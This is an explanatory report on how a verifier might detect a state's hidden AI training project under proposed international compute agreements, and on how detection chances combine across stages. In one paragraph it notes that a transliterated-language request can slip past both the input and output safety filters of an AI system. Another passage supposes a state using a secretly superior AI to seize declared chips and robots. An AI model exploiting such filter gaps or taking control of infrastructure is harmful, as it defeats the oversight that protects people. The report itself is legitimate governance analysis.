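# The chance of detecting a hidden AI computing project before it finishes training

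## What a hidden AI computing project involves

A covert compute project is an undeclared effort to assemble and run enough AI chips to break the limits of an international agreement on AI. The agreements that researchers have drafted so far would cap the computation used to train a model, but none is in force. Their drafters worry a great deal about secret cheating because a state that complies while its rival secretly continues could end up worse off than if it had never signed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that the political feasibility of such an agreement can depend on whether each member can tell that the others are complying. The state or international body that checks compliance is called the verifier.

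### Chips, data centers and training runs

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During a training run, computers repeatedly adjust these weights until the model predicts its training data well. This takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and specialists measure the size of a run by the total number of these operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. It also needs chips, but a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic used in training.

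An AI chip is a processor that does this kind of arithmetic in parallel. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. An H100-equivalent is that much computing power from any type of chip. Developers of the most capable models connect many thousands of chips in a data center, which is one or more buildings with servers, a fast internal network, a power supply and cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

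All this equipment turns electricity into heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server. With networking added, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 to 150 megawatts (MW), more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Ten thousand draw somewhat over 10 MW, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how AI agreements might be enforced, rounds to 10 MW. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a site that uses them draws less power for the same number of H100-equivalents.

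AI progress depends on data and algorithms as well as computing power, but this report counts computing power because chips are physical, expensive and specialized, and very few companies can make them. Data and algorithms fit on a disk, and anyone can copy them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines.

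The measure becomes less effective over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Four years at that rate would cut the required computation about eightyfold, and a violator would have a smaller facility to hide. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research as well as chips.

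### The agreements a hidden project would break

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and their draft is among the strictest. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Some public models already exceed the ban's threshold. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

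Other proposals would allow much more. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same ceiling for the plan in Chapter 8 of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The "pause button" scheme of Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four don't specify a limit because they deal with methods of checking. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for the other four, with computing speeds converted at 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100.

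| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on size or speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of an existing model) | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
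| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

A hidden project could be almost any size. Three servers in a closet would breach the cluster limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, while breaching Aguirre's outright ban on computing above a set speed would take a facility of 130 MW or more. The smaller breach would be much less useful to the violator, because at 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,000 would need about a month.

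At the start of December 2026 these were all still proposals, and Washington and Beijing had publicly discussed only narrower measures. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's announcement that a bilateral dialogue would meet by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) In mid-November a mechanism for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The accord commits the United States and nine partners to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. That cooperation would help any future verifier, but China did not sign the accord, which as reported sets no limit on training. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen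 a few days later and agreed, according to the US Treasury Secretary, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing the training of frontier models for perhaps ten years. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes the plan in an interview with two of them. Under the proposal, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make "inference-only" chips instead. A secret project would then have to use existing training-capable chips or find a way to manufacture its own.

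### The five stages

A state that wanted to break one of these agreements in secret would have to get chips, prepare a site, supply it with power, run the machines and then use the model.

A state can start acquiring chips before an agreement exists and then leave some of them undeclared. Otherwise it has to divert, smuggle or manufacture them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today, given its size and complexity. The evidence at this stage is mostly on paper. It includes payments, shipments and, most importantly, a gap between the number of chips that factories made and the number that inspectors can account for. That gap remains until someone explains it, so an auditor can still find it years after delivery.

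The site needs a building, a network and a great deal of cooling. The building may be small. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the footprint of a 10,000-H100 facility at roughly 2,000 square meters, about the size of a large supermarket. A facility of this size is cooled by arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which look out of place because they are rare on buildings so small. Construction also leaves permits, equipment orders, and contractors who remember the job.

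The project needs either a grid connection, with a substation and lines that can carry the load, or its own generators and a steady supply of fuel. A data center draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings draw far less at night. A utility would notice 10 MW of constant demand, but it could not tell from the meter alone what the power was for, since cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have similar load profiles.

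Once the machines are running, the project needs technicians to maintain the hardware and researchers who know how to train a large model. There are few such researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people worldwide whose work bears on frontier AI development. Some of them would have to leave their usual work or lie about it. They would also keep written records, because research is hard to do without notes on ideas and experiments. The site also gives off heat for as long as it operates.

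The state trains the model to use it, whether for cyber operations, weapons research or developing an even better model. Using it also requires chips and power. Its use may also reveal the project, though only after training has finished, if it produces results that the state's declared systems could not have produced. Scher's catalog of verification methods includes tests for such unexplained gains in capability, but he lists them for organizations that have already declared themselves. A government that used its model only for internal analysis might reveal very little.

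The stages overlap. Planners hire staff and order chips during construction, and one hall can start operating while the next is still being built. Evidence also outlasts the stage that produced it. A cooling tower that nobody noticed during construction is still there in the third year of operation, and an engineer who leaves the project still knows about it. A verifier therefore has several chances to find some of the same evidence, which makes it harder to multiply the chances of detection at each stage as if they were independent.

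### How a verifier could find out

The verifier's means fall into six groups.

- Chip records follow each AI chip from the factory through packaging and sale to the data center that houses it.
- Satellites photograph buildings and cooling equipment, in visible light and infrared, without the target state's permission.
- Power data, chiefly from utilities, show large loads that barely change between day and night.
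- Intercepted communications can expose orders, recruitment or the project's own internal traffic.
- Human sources include whistleblowers, spies, and researchers who give something away in an interview.
- Inspections put outsiders inside a building, where they can count chips and examine records.

Specialists disagree about which of these detection methods deserve the most trust. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on satellites for sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. They count whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as full "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others, though they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking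 chips to relying on detecting secret data centers, partly because a developer may be able to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

Most of these means at first raise only a suspicion. Cooling towers on an unmarked building, a flat load of 12 MW and a missing consignment of chips can each have an innocent explanation, and even together they may not persuade a government that would prefer not to act. A violation is established when the evidence is strong enough to act on, such as an inspector's count of undeclared chips in a running data center. Secret intelligence falls between the two. It may convince the state that collected it, but Baker and colleagues observe that third parties find it harder to verify, and a state may be unwilling to reveal how it knows. Inspection could settle the question if the suspected state lets the inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives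 its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which cannot be refused, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

Detection also has to come early enough for a response to stop the project before it reaches its aim, and much of the technical literature does not address whether it would. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their analysis ends at detection and does not specify a response. For a project whose aim is a trained model, the natural deadline is the end of the training run. After that, somebody can copy the weights to another site, and closing the original data center no longer removes the model. Scher and colleagues similarly argue for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards a verifier would have to control inference as well as training.

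Scher and colleagues also concede that, because their draft agreement lets existing chips keep working under supervision, a state that defied it might build a dangerous system quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. If the world had dismantled its chips and the supply chain behind them, the same state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce it would be enough even with the chips in place. Whether they are right depends on how long the steps after the first suspicion take. If inspectors need three months to gain entry and agree on what they saw, a tip that arrives two months before the end of a run comes too late.

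## Three views on whether a hidden project would be caught in time

Researchers disagree about whether a verifier would ever get such a tip, and about how much it matters if none comes. Some expect a large hidden project to come to light because its staff would have to keep it secret for years. Others consider the search for hidden sites the weakest part of verification and would rather track chips. A third view is that a verifier need not catch everything, as long as a hidden project would be too small to matter or too risky to start. Several researchers hold more than one of these views. No state has yet tried to verify an agreement of this kind, so all three views rest on estimates and analogies.

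### A large project would have to stay hidden for years

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes long scenarios about the future of AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of Plan A, describes the arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace the chips that already exist, and move them to data centers that the other country's auditors can inspect. AI development continues there under a shared limit on capability. The two governments raise the limit together until the mid-2030s, then pause with AI at about the level of the best human experts.

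In one branch of the scenario, China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 650 to 750 MW if they were all H100s. A member of the AI Futures Project team, answering a reader's question about this branch, wrote that others would very likely detect a project of that size. The team was more confident that by 2040 new tools such as reliable lie detectors would leave little doubt that no hidden project existed.

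The case for this view depends on how long a hidden project runs, because it has to hide all of its traces every year. If the chance of discovery is one in five each year, the project has about a one in nine chance of lasting ten years undetected.

The yearly chance of detection might also rise. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter considering a much longer shutdown of AI argued that undeclared chips would become harder to keep over time. Leaders and staff turn over, and any newcomer may have a change of heart or leak. Hiding chips may come to seem more outrageous, and intelligence agencies' work accumulates. Another commenter believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a project that runs for a decade would have to replace its chips after the agreement's controls were in place.

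Large facilities are also easier for a verifier to detect. Scher and Thiergart call 100,000 H100s in one place "a large and likely detectable quantity", and Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a facility of that size is difficult to hide. These are judgments, since neither pair measured how often states succeed in hiding such a facility.

The argument is strong only for slow projects. If the chance of detection is one in five per year, a project that needs six months has about an 11 percent chance of being discovered before it finishes.

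The lie detectors also provide only uncertain support for this view. Elsewhere in the discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project team said there was about a two-in-three chance that AI at the level of top human experts would produce them, and that they weren't essential to the case for Plan A. Without them, the view depends on ordinary detection, about which the team was less confident. States have also moved chips on this scale before. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls.

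### Hidden sites are harder to control than known chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs. The verifier has to stop anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules, make sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and find existing undeclared chips. They argue that finding undeclared chips is the first of these jobs to become impossible as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

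The other two jobs have a fallback. If monitoring leaves doubts about a declared facility, the verifier can have the facility's power cut. If somebody is diverting new chips, governments can halt production at the handful of factories that make them. Both measures would be drastic but would work, at least technically. Neither does anything about an undeclared building full of chips, so a verifier who can't find such buildings can monitor only the chips that states choose to declare.

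Smaller facilities are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to check. Public records are incomplete even for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a catalog by the research organization Epoch AI that locates the buildings housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The catalog covers only facilities large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so a determined search would find more, but it would start with a very incomplete map.

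Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chance of detection could still be high, since even a verifier with a 90 percent chance of finding such a site couldn't rule one out. They say that concealment needs more study and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in open research. Their estimate that satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is hiding them comes from a single analysis.

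They also point out that the verifier could need to search only once. If it tracks every new chip from the factory onward, it only has to look for chips that existed when the agreement began.

Scher and Thiergart also worry about small sites, which is why they prefer tracking chips. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, which draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters would hold as many chips as the single site they expect a verifier to detect. Training one model across all twenty would be less efficient, but if it cost, say, 30 percent more, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

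They have two further reasons. Most data centers have nothing to do with AI. In a 2024 estimate they cite, other work used more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity, though the share has probably fallen since. Inspectors with a right to visit every data center would therefore mostly see irrelevant machines, and that right would be hard to negotiate because some of the non-AI centers run classified government networks. Chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, which inspectors could watch.

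Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data center construction as well. Their claim about 5,000-chip clusters applies only if the state has the chips. Tracking chips from the factory makes that condition hard to meet in future years, but it does nothing about chips that disappeared before tracking started.

### A verifier may not have to catch everyone

Plan A also argues that some failure is tolerable. The branch with the Chinese project assumes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. A hidden project with 500,000 would have a quarter of one percent of the total. Since computing power drives much of AI progress, the AI Futures Project team expects such a project to advance very slowly. Astral Codex Ten describes a more pessimistic case in which inspectors trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and China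 uses all the rest to build the most dangerous military AI it can. Even then, by the team's calculation, the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and Plan A is meant to have achieved its purpose by that time.

The argument depends on the declared part of the world's computing power staying large. Plan A deliberately lets that part grow while holding back the invention of better algorithms, which a hidden project could copy. A project stuck with its original chips would have a smaller share of the world's computing power every year. A total shutdown would remove this protection. In one reply, a member of the AI Futures Project team wrote that 100,000 hidden chips would give little geostrategic advantage under Plan A but might give a good deal in a world that had dismantled its chip industry.

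Imperfect detection can still deter a hidden project. Cryptographers have modeled this kind of deterrence in a similar problem, where parties who don't trust each other have to carry out a computation together. Protocols that stop a participant who will try anything tend to be slow. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, 2007) proposed designing instead for a "covert adversary" who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. The protocol then only has to expose cheating with some guaranteed probability, called the deterrence factor. A probability of one half may be enough if the consequences of being caught are severe enough.

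For a hidden AI project, let *G* be what the state gains if the project succeeds and *L* what it loses, compared with keeping the agreement, if others stop and punish it. Let *p* be the chance that they detect it in time and *q* the chance that they then act. Cheating is a bad bet when

*pq* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the punishment is three times as large as the gain from success, the right-hand side is 25 percent. A verifier whose findings always lead to action needs to catch just over one project in four. If governments act on only half of its findings, it needs to catch more than half. If they act on one in five, even perfect detection doesn't deter a hidden project.

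A commenter on Plan A made a numerical argument of this kind. He preferred an agreement under which governments destroy most AI chips and the machines that make them. He thought espionage would then uncover a hidden project with a probability of over 70 percent, and that other states would very likely bomb it. If "very likely" means 90 percent, the chance of both is at least 63 percent, and a punishment about 0.6 times as large as the prize would be enough to deter the project. But the 70 percent is one person's guess, and it is the chance that spies would find the project at all, which is easier than finding it in time. It also doesn't apply to Plan A, under which the chip industry survives.

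This differs from cryptography in two ways. First, a protocol's designers can prove its deterrence factor, but nobody can prove *p* for a search by spies and satellites, and the would-be cheat acts on its own guess. Second, the gain from cheating, *G*, isn't fixed. A government that expects permanent military superiority from its model may value success so highly that no believable punishment outweighs it. A government also has more to gain from cheating if it suspects its rival of cheating, because honesty could leave it behind. But if a hidden project can't achieve much with its small share of computing power, *G* is low and a mediocre verifier may deter it.

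The weakest term may be *q*. Plan A relies on a threat it calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", under which each side could destroy the other's AI chips if the deal collapsed. One critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this would deter open violations but not the usual kind, which is quiet, deniable, and too small to trigger retaliation. He pointed out that people seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear program, but nobody launched one.

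### Objections to the claim that a small project is harmless

Readers of Plan A also questioned the idea that a slow hidden project can be left alone. One asked why the project would need more than ten years to do what an unrestrained race would do in about one year in the same scenario, especially since Plan A requires laboratories to publish their research. The AI Futures Project team answered that the hidden project has far fewer chips, but conceded that it is uncertain how much algorithmic progress would leak to it.

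Declared AI research uses about 100 million H100-equivalents, 200 times the hidden project's computing power. If progress were proportional to chips, the hidden project would need two centuries. An estimate of a decade or so therefore assumes that additional chips bring steeply diminishing returns, that the project borrows a lot from published work, or both. Small changes in those assumptions could move the date by years in either direction.

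Other critics worry more directly about published research. One thought that somebody would probably discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Half a million chips would then be a large number. The AI Futures Project team replied that compulsory publication discourages this research, because a company gains little from paying for discoveries that its competitors get free. According to another commenter, the Plan A author Romeo Dean has since said on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress has to depend mostly on regulation rather than publication.

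The critic proposed confining advanced research to vetted scientists, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A third participant pointed out that both governments would then know about any breakthrough algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The restrictions would keep the algorithm from small groups but not from the two states best able to hide a large project.

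Another objection is that a hidden project with the best model in the world could be dangerous even with few chips of its own. Under Plan A there would be enormous declared data centers, a robot economy and fleets of drones. The commenter who favored destroying the chip industry suggested that a state with a secretly superior AI could use it to plan the seizure of a few percent of the declared chips, then put the AI in charge of them and the robots. In a world without all that equipment, the state would have to build it first, and others would notice. The AI Futures Project team worried that a hidden project would have little competition in a world without that equipment, and said it wasn't obvious which arrangement was safer.

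The seizure requires the hidden model to overtake the declared ones, so this objection depends on the estimate of the project's speed. The verifier has a decade to find the project if the estimate is right, but if leaked algorithms cut that to two or three years, the project's small stock of chips is little reassurance.

One commenter argued that each country would always gain power from an AI somewhat stronger than the agreement allows. If both became more afraid of AI, they would agree on a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed that one. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by cheating. That is true, but the arrangement Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten is supposed to work even if each side assumes the other is cheating as hard as it can.

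### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement comes from considering projects of different sizes. The last two columns show how long each quantity of chips, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would take to reach the lowest and highest training limits among the proposed agreements.

| H100-equivalents | Judgment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 in one place | A state could probably hide them (Scher and Thiergart) | 6 days | 16 years |
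| 10,000 in one place | Mostly detectable, but nobody can rule out a concealed site (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 in one place | Likely detectable (Scher and Thiergart); difficult to conceal (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 500,000 in total | Very likely detected, and slow to reach superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | 83 minutes | 2 months |

These judgments can all be true. The project that the AI Futures Project team calls small is five times the size of the single site that Scher and Thiergart expect a verifier to find. It is small only compared with the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents, and slow only in that it would take many years to reach superintelligence. It could still exceed the strictest proposed limit on a training run within hours, so Plan A's decade offers little reassurance under an agreement that treats any run over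 that limit as dangerous.

What remains in dispute comes down to seven questions.

1. Do the chances of detection at each stage accumulate, or does a state that keeps secrets well defeat several methods at once? Confidence that a long project will come to light depends on the answer.
2. Can a state obtain enough chips unnoticed? Scher and Thiergart's small clusters are a threat only if it can.
3. Can it hide the site and the power supply, particularly in the range from 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents?
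4. Would running the machines or using the model give the project away? A state that seized declared data centers would reveal itself, but perhaps too late.
5. Would an employee or a spy reveal it, as the commenter with the 70 percent estimate expects?
6. Does a project have to pass through every stage? A state that set chips aside before the agreement, or already had a suitable building, would give the verifier fewer opportunities.
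7. Would detection come before the training run ends? The table suggests that the time available could be anything from an hour to more than a decade, depending on the number of chips and the limit they are meant to break.

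## How chances of detection combine across stages

A verifier that misses a hidden project during construction may still find it when the site starts drawing power or the machines start running. Modest chances of detection at several stages can therefore combine into a good chance overall, though the overall chance is lower if the same projects tend to escape notice at every stage. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of independent methods to find more than any one method, but they don't give a probability for any stage. The stage figures in the examples that follow are therefore invented to show the arithmetic.

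### Multiplying the chances of escape

Let *p*₁ be the chance that the verifier detects a project during its first stage. Let *p*₂ be the chance that it does so during the second stage, given that it missed the project in the first, and so on. A fraction 1 − *p*₁ of projects get through the first stage. Of those, a fraction 1 − *p*₂ also get through the second, which leaves (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) of the original number. After *n* stages the cumulative detection chance is

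1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

The formula is exact however the stages are connected, as long as each *p* is the chance of detecting a project that has escaped detection so far. Estimates seldom come in that form. An analyst who thinks satellites would reveal 30 percent of secret construction sites probably means 30 percent of all such sites, but the formula requires the percentage among sites whose builders have already acquired thousands of chips unnoticed. The two percentages are the same only if the stages are independent, meaning that knowing that a project escaped one stage doesn't change its estimated chance of detection at the next.

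Suppose the chances of detection are 20 percent at chip acquisition, 30 percent at construction, 25 percent at power provisioning, 20 percent during operation and 30 percent when the state uses the model.

| Stage | Stage detection chance | Cumulative detection chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chip acquisition | 20% | 20% |
| Site construction | 30% | 44% |
| Power provisioning | 25% | 58% |
| Operation | 20% | 66% |
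| Model use | 30% | 76% |

The verifier has at most a 30 percent chance of detecting a project at each stage, but it finds 66 percent of projects by the end of the training run. Detection during model use adds another ten percentage points, but by then the state has its model. If the chances at the four stages before model use were half as large, the

 verifier would find 40 percent of projects by the end of the run. This is more than half of 66 percent because a project missed at an early stage can still be found later.

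Security engineers use the same formula for safeguards in series. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of successive filters around an AI system to find how many harmful requests get past all of them, then lists cases where this gives the wrong result. The same trick can fool both a model and the model checking its work if they come from the same provider. A request in transliterated Telugu that the input filter can't parse will also get past the output filter. For requests like these, the second filter adds almost no protection, even if its average miss rate is very low.

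### When the same projects escape every time

Something similar could happen with hidden data centers. Suppose that half of all projects are well hidden, and the verifier has only a 5 percent chance of finding each one at each of the first four stages. The other half are careless, and the chances are 35, 55, 45 and 35 percent. The averages across all projects are still 20, 30, 25 and 20 percent, but the verifier now finds 54 percent of projects by the end of the run, instead of the 66 percent it would find if every project had the average chances. It catches about 90 percent of the careless projects and 19 percent of the well-hidden ones.

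The four stages often catch the same projects, which makes the overall chance of detection lower than it would be if the stages were independent. A careless project that would have been caught at three stages still counts as only one detection, while well-hidden projects get through all four stages about 80% of the time.

The exact formula still holds if the chance of detection used for each stage is the chance for projects that escaped the earlier stages. That chance changes from stage to stage because the verifier catches careless projects much faster than well-hidden ones.

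| Stage | Average chance over all projects | Chance for projects not yet detected | Well-hidden share of projects remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip acquisition | 20% | 20% | 59% |
| Site construction | 30% | 25% | 76% |
| Power provisioning | 25% | 15% | 84% |
| Operation | 20% | 10% | 89% |

By the time the machines are running, the verifier's chance of finding a project it has not yet detected is half what you would expect from the average. This is because most of the remaining projects are ones it was always likely to miss, not because its methods have become less effective.

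With two stages, the error from assuming independence equals the covariance of the two detection chances, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. The share of projects that escape both stages is the product of the two average chances of escape plus this covariance. Here every project is 15 points above or below average at acquisition and 25 points above or below at construction, always in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.15 × 0.25, or 3.75 percentage points. The share that escapes both stages is therefore 59.75 percent, rather than the 56 percent expected if the stages were independent.

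A stronger connection between the stages would lower the cumulative chance further. If every project that gave itself away at any stage also did so during construction, the other three stages would add nothing and the cumulative chance would be 30 percent. At the opposite extreme, if no project gave itself away at more than one stage, the chances would add up to 95 percent. The four averages are therefore compatible with anything from 30 to 95 percent, and estimating each more precisely doesn't narrow the range much.

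This matters most for the claim that a long project will almost certainly be detected. The one-in-nine chance of lasting ten years undetected assumed that every project faces the same 20 percent risk of detection each year. If 20 percent is instead the average across projects, with half facing a 5 percent risk and half facing 35 percent, about 31 percent last ten years, and nearly all of those are from the lower-risk half.

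That calculation assumes that a well-hidden project stays well hidden. This may be too pessimistic, since staff turnover could make a disciplined project sloppy. If projects move between the two groups over time, the yearly chances become more nearly independent and the ten-year figure moves back toward one in nine. A training run of a few months leaves little time for such changes.

Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a hidden project, then finds nothing in all four stages. If the stages are independent, the chance falls to 3.6 percent. With the two kinds of project, it falls only to 4.9 percent, and any project that exists is probably well hidden. Another year of the same searches would then add little reassurance.

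### What might connect the stages

Small size is the clearest reason that several detection methods might fail together. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite surveillance, aircraft and power monitoring all become less effective as a site shrinks. Human sources also become scarcer, since a smaller facility employs fewer people and attracts less attention. Deliberate concealment can also hide several of these signs at once.

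Detection methods can also fail together because a state controls its own territory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft need access to the airspace and power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities. A government can refuse both and threaten potential whistleblowers, so all three methods may fail in the same country for the same political reason.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent", but two layers that could each verify compliance alone may still fail in the same cases. Baker and colleagues write that whistleblower programs depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected. A small, committed staff would weaken both. Three of the remaining layers rely on security features inside chips or on devices attached to them, and an undeclared site with chips from before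 the agreement might have neither. The redundancy among the layers is therefore greatest at declared data centers.

The verifier can also be a common cause of missed detections. If one group of analysts interprets the satellite images, power data and shipping records, and wrongly believes that a region has no suitable sites, it may dismiss all three kinds of evidence. A shortage of money or a government that doesn't want to know would have a similar effect.

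Some of these causes are easier to allow for than others. A verifier can make separate estimates for sites of 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, which removes most of the correlation between stages that differences in size cause. It can do the same for countries with and without cooperative utilities. But it can't sort hidden projects by how well they keep secrets, because it would have to know about them first.

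Another error is to count the same source of exposure at two stages. An engineer who joins during construction and stays for the training run could inform on the project in either period, but most of the people who might talk in the second period are those who didn't talk in the first. *TEE-BFT* (2025), a model of collusion among data center providers, avoids this double counting. If each member of a group has an independent chance *q* of exposing it, the chance that a group of *m* gets exposed is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵐ*. The model counts the risk from all but one of the members the plot needs during recruitment, so the later attempt adds only the extra risk from the last member.

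If each of ten members has a 5 percent chance of talking, recruitment carries a 37 percent risk of detection and the attempt itself adds about three percentage points, for a total of 40 percent. Treating recruitment and execution as independent stages would give 62 percent, but that would be correct only if every member had another 5 percent chance of talking during execution. People may well have second thoughts during a long project, so the risk for a hidden data center is probably between 40 and 62 percent.

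### When one clue leads to another

Connections between stages can also help the verifier. A gap in a chip manufacturer's records may not be enough to count as detection, but analysts can use it to choose which company to investigate, then use the company's addresses to decide where to point a satellite. Epoch AI built its catalog of large data centers in roughly this way. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found candidates through public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images.

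Suppose, in the original five-stage example, that two in five of the projects that get through acquisition leave a clue of this kind, and that the clue raises the verifier's chance of finding the construction site from 30 to 60 percent. The average chance of detection at the construction stage then rises to 42 percent. The chance of detection by the end of the run rises from 66 to 72 percent, even though the verifier has no new satellites or better images.

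A tip that narrows the search helps most with methods that are accurate but labor-intensive. Investigators could easily interview the staff of five warehouses, but not of every warehouse in a large country. Such a method might have a tiny chance of success in a blind search and a high chance after a tip, so an estimate based on blind searches would make it look nearly useless.

Following up clues probably can't fully make up for how much a common cause lowers the overall chance of detection, because careless projects leave most of the clues. If well-hidden projects leave none, following up clues raises the chance of detecting careless projects above the 90 percent in the earlier example but leaves the chance for well-hidden ones at 19 percent. Tracking every chip from the factory is valuable partly because it could reveal a discrepancy even when the people who took the chips were careful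 afterwards.

### Rates of detection over time

Stages are a crude unit of time. Construction may take six months or three years, it overlaps with other stages, and a 30 percent chance of detection means something different in each case. The alternative is a hazard rate, λ, which is the rate of detection per year for a project that the verifier hasn't yet found. If the rate at time *t* is λ(*t*), the chance that a project remains undetected until then is

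*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫λ d*t*),

with the integral running from the start of the project to time *t*. If the rate is constant, this is simply *e* to the power −λ*t*.

The detection rate for a stage is −ln(1 − *p*) divided by the stage's length in years, where *p* is the chance of detection during that stage. A 30 percent chance over 18 months of construction gives 0.357 / 1.5, or about 0.24 per year. At the same rate, a builder who finished in nine months would face a 16 percent chance. When stages overlap, their rates can be added, provided that neither rate already includes detections through the other stage. If power provisioning carries a 25 percent chance over one year, its rate is 0.29 per year, and the combined rate while both activities are under way is 0.53 per year.

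A constant rate is often unrealistic. The risk of detection may jump when a convoy of equipment arrives and then fall to almost nothing for months. The formula can account for this with a separate rate for each period, but there is even less evidence for those rates than for the stage averages.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar reasoning to chips that inspectors can examine. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors periodically sample chips and look for traces of a large training run. A violator who used fewer chips for longer would make each sample less likely to include one of them, but Shavit calculates that even a run 100 times longer would reduce the probability of detection by less than 5 percent.

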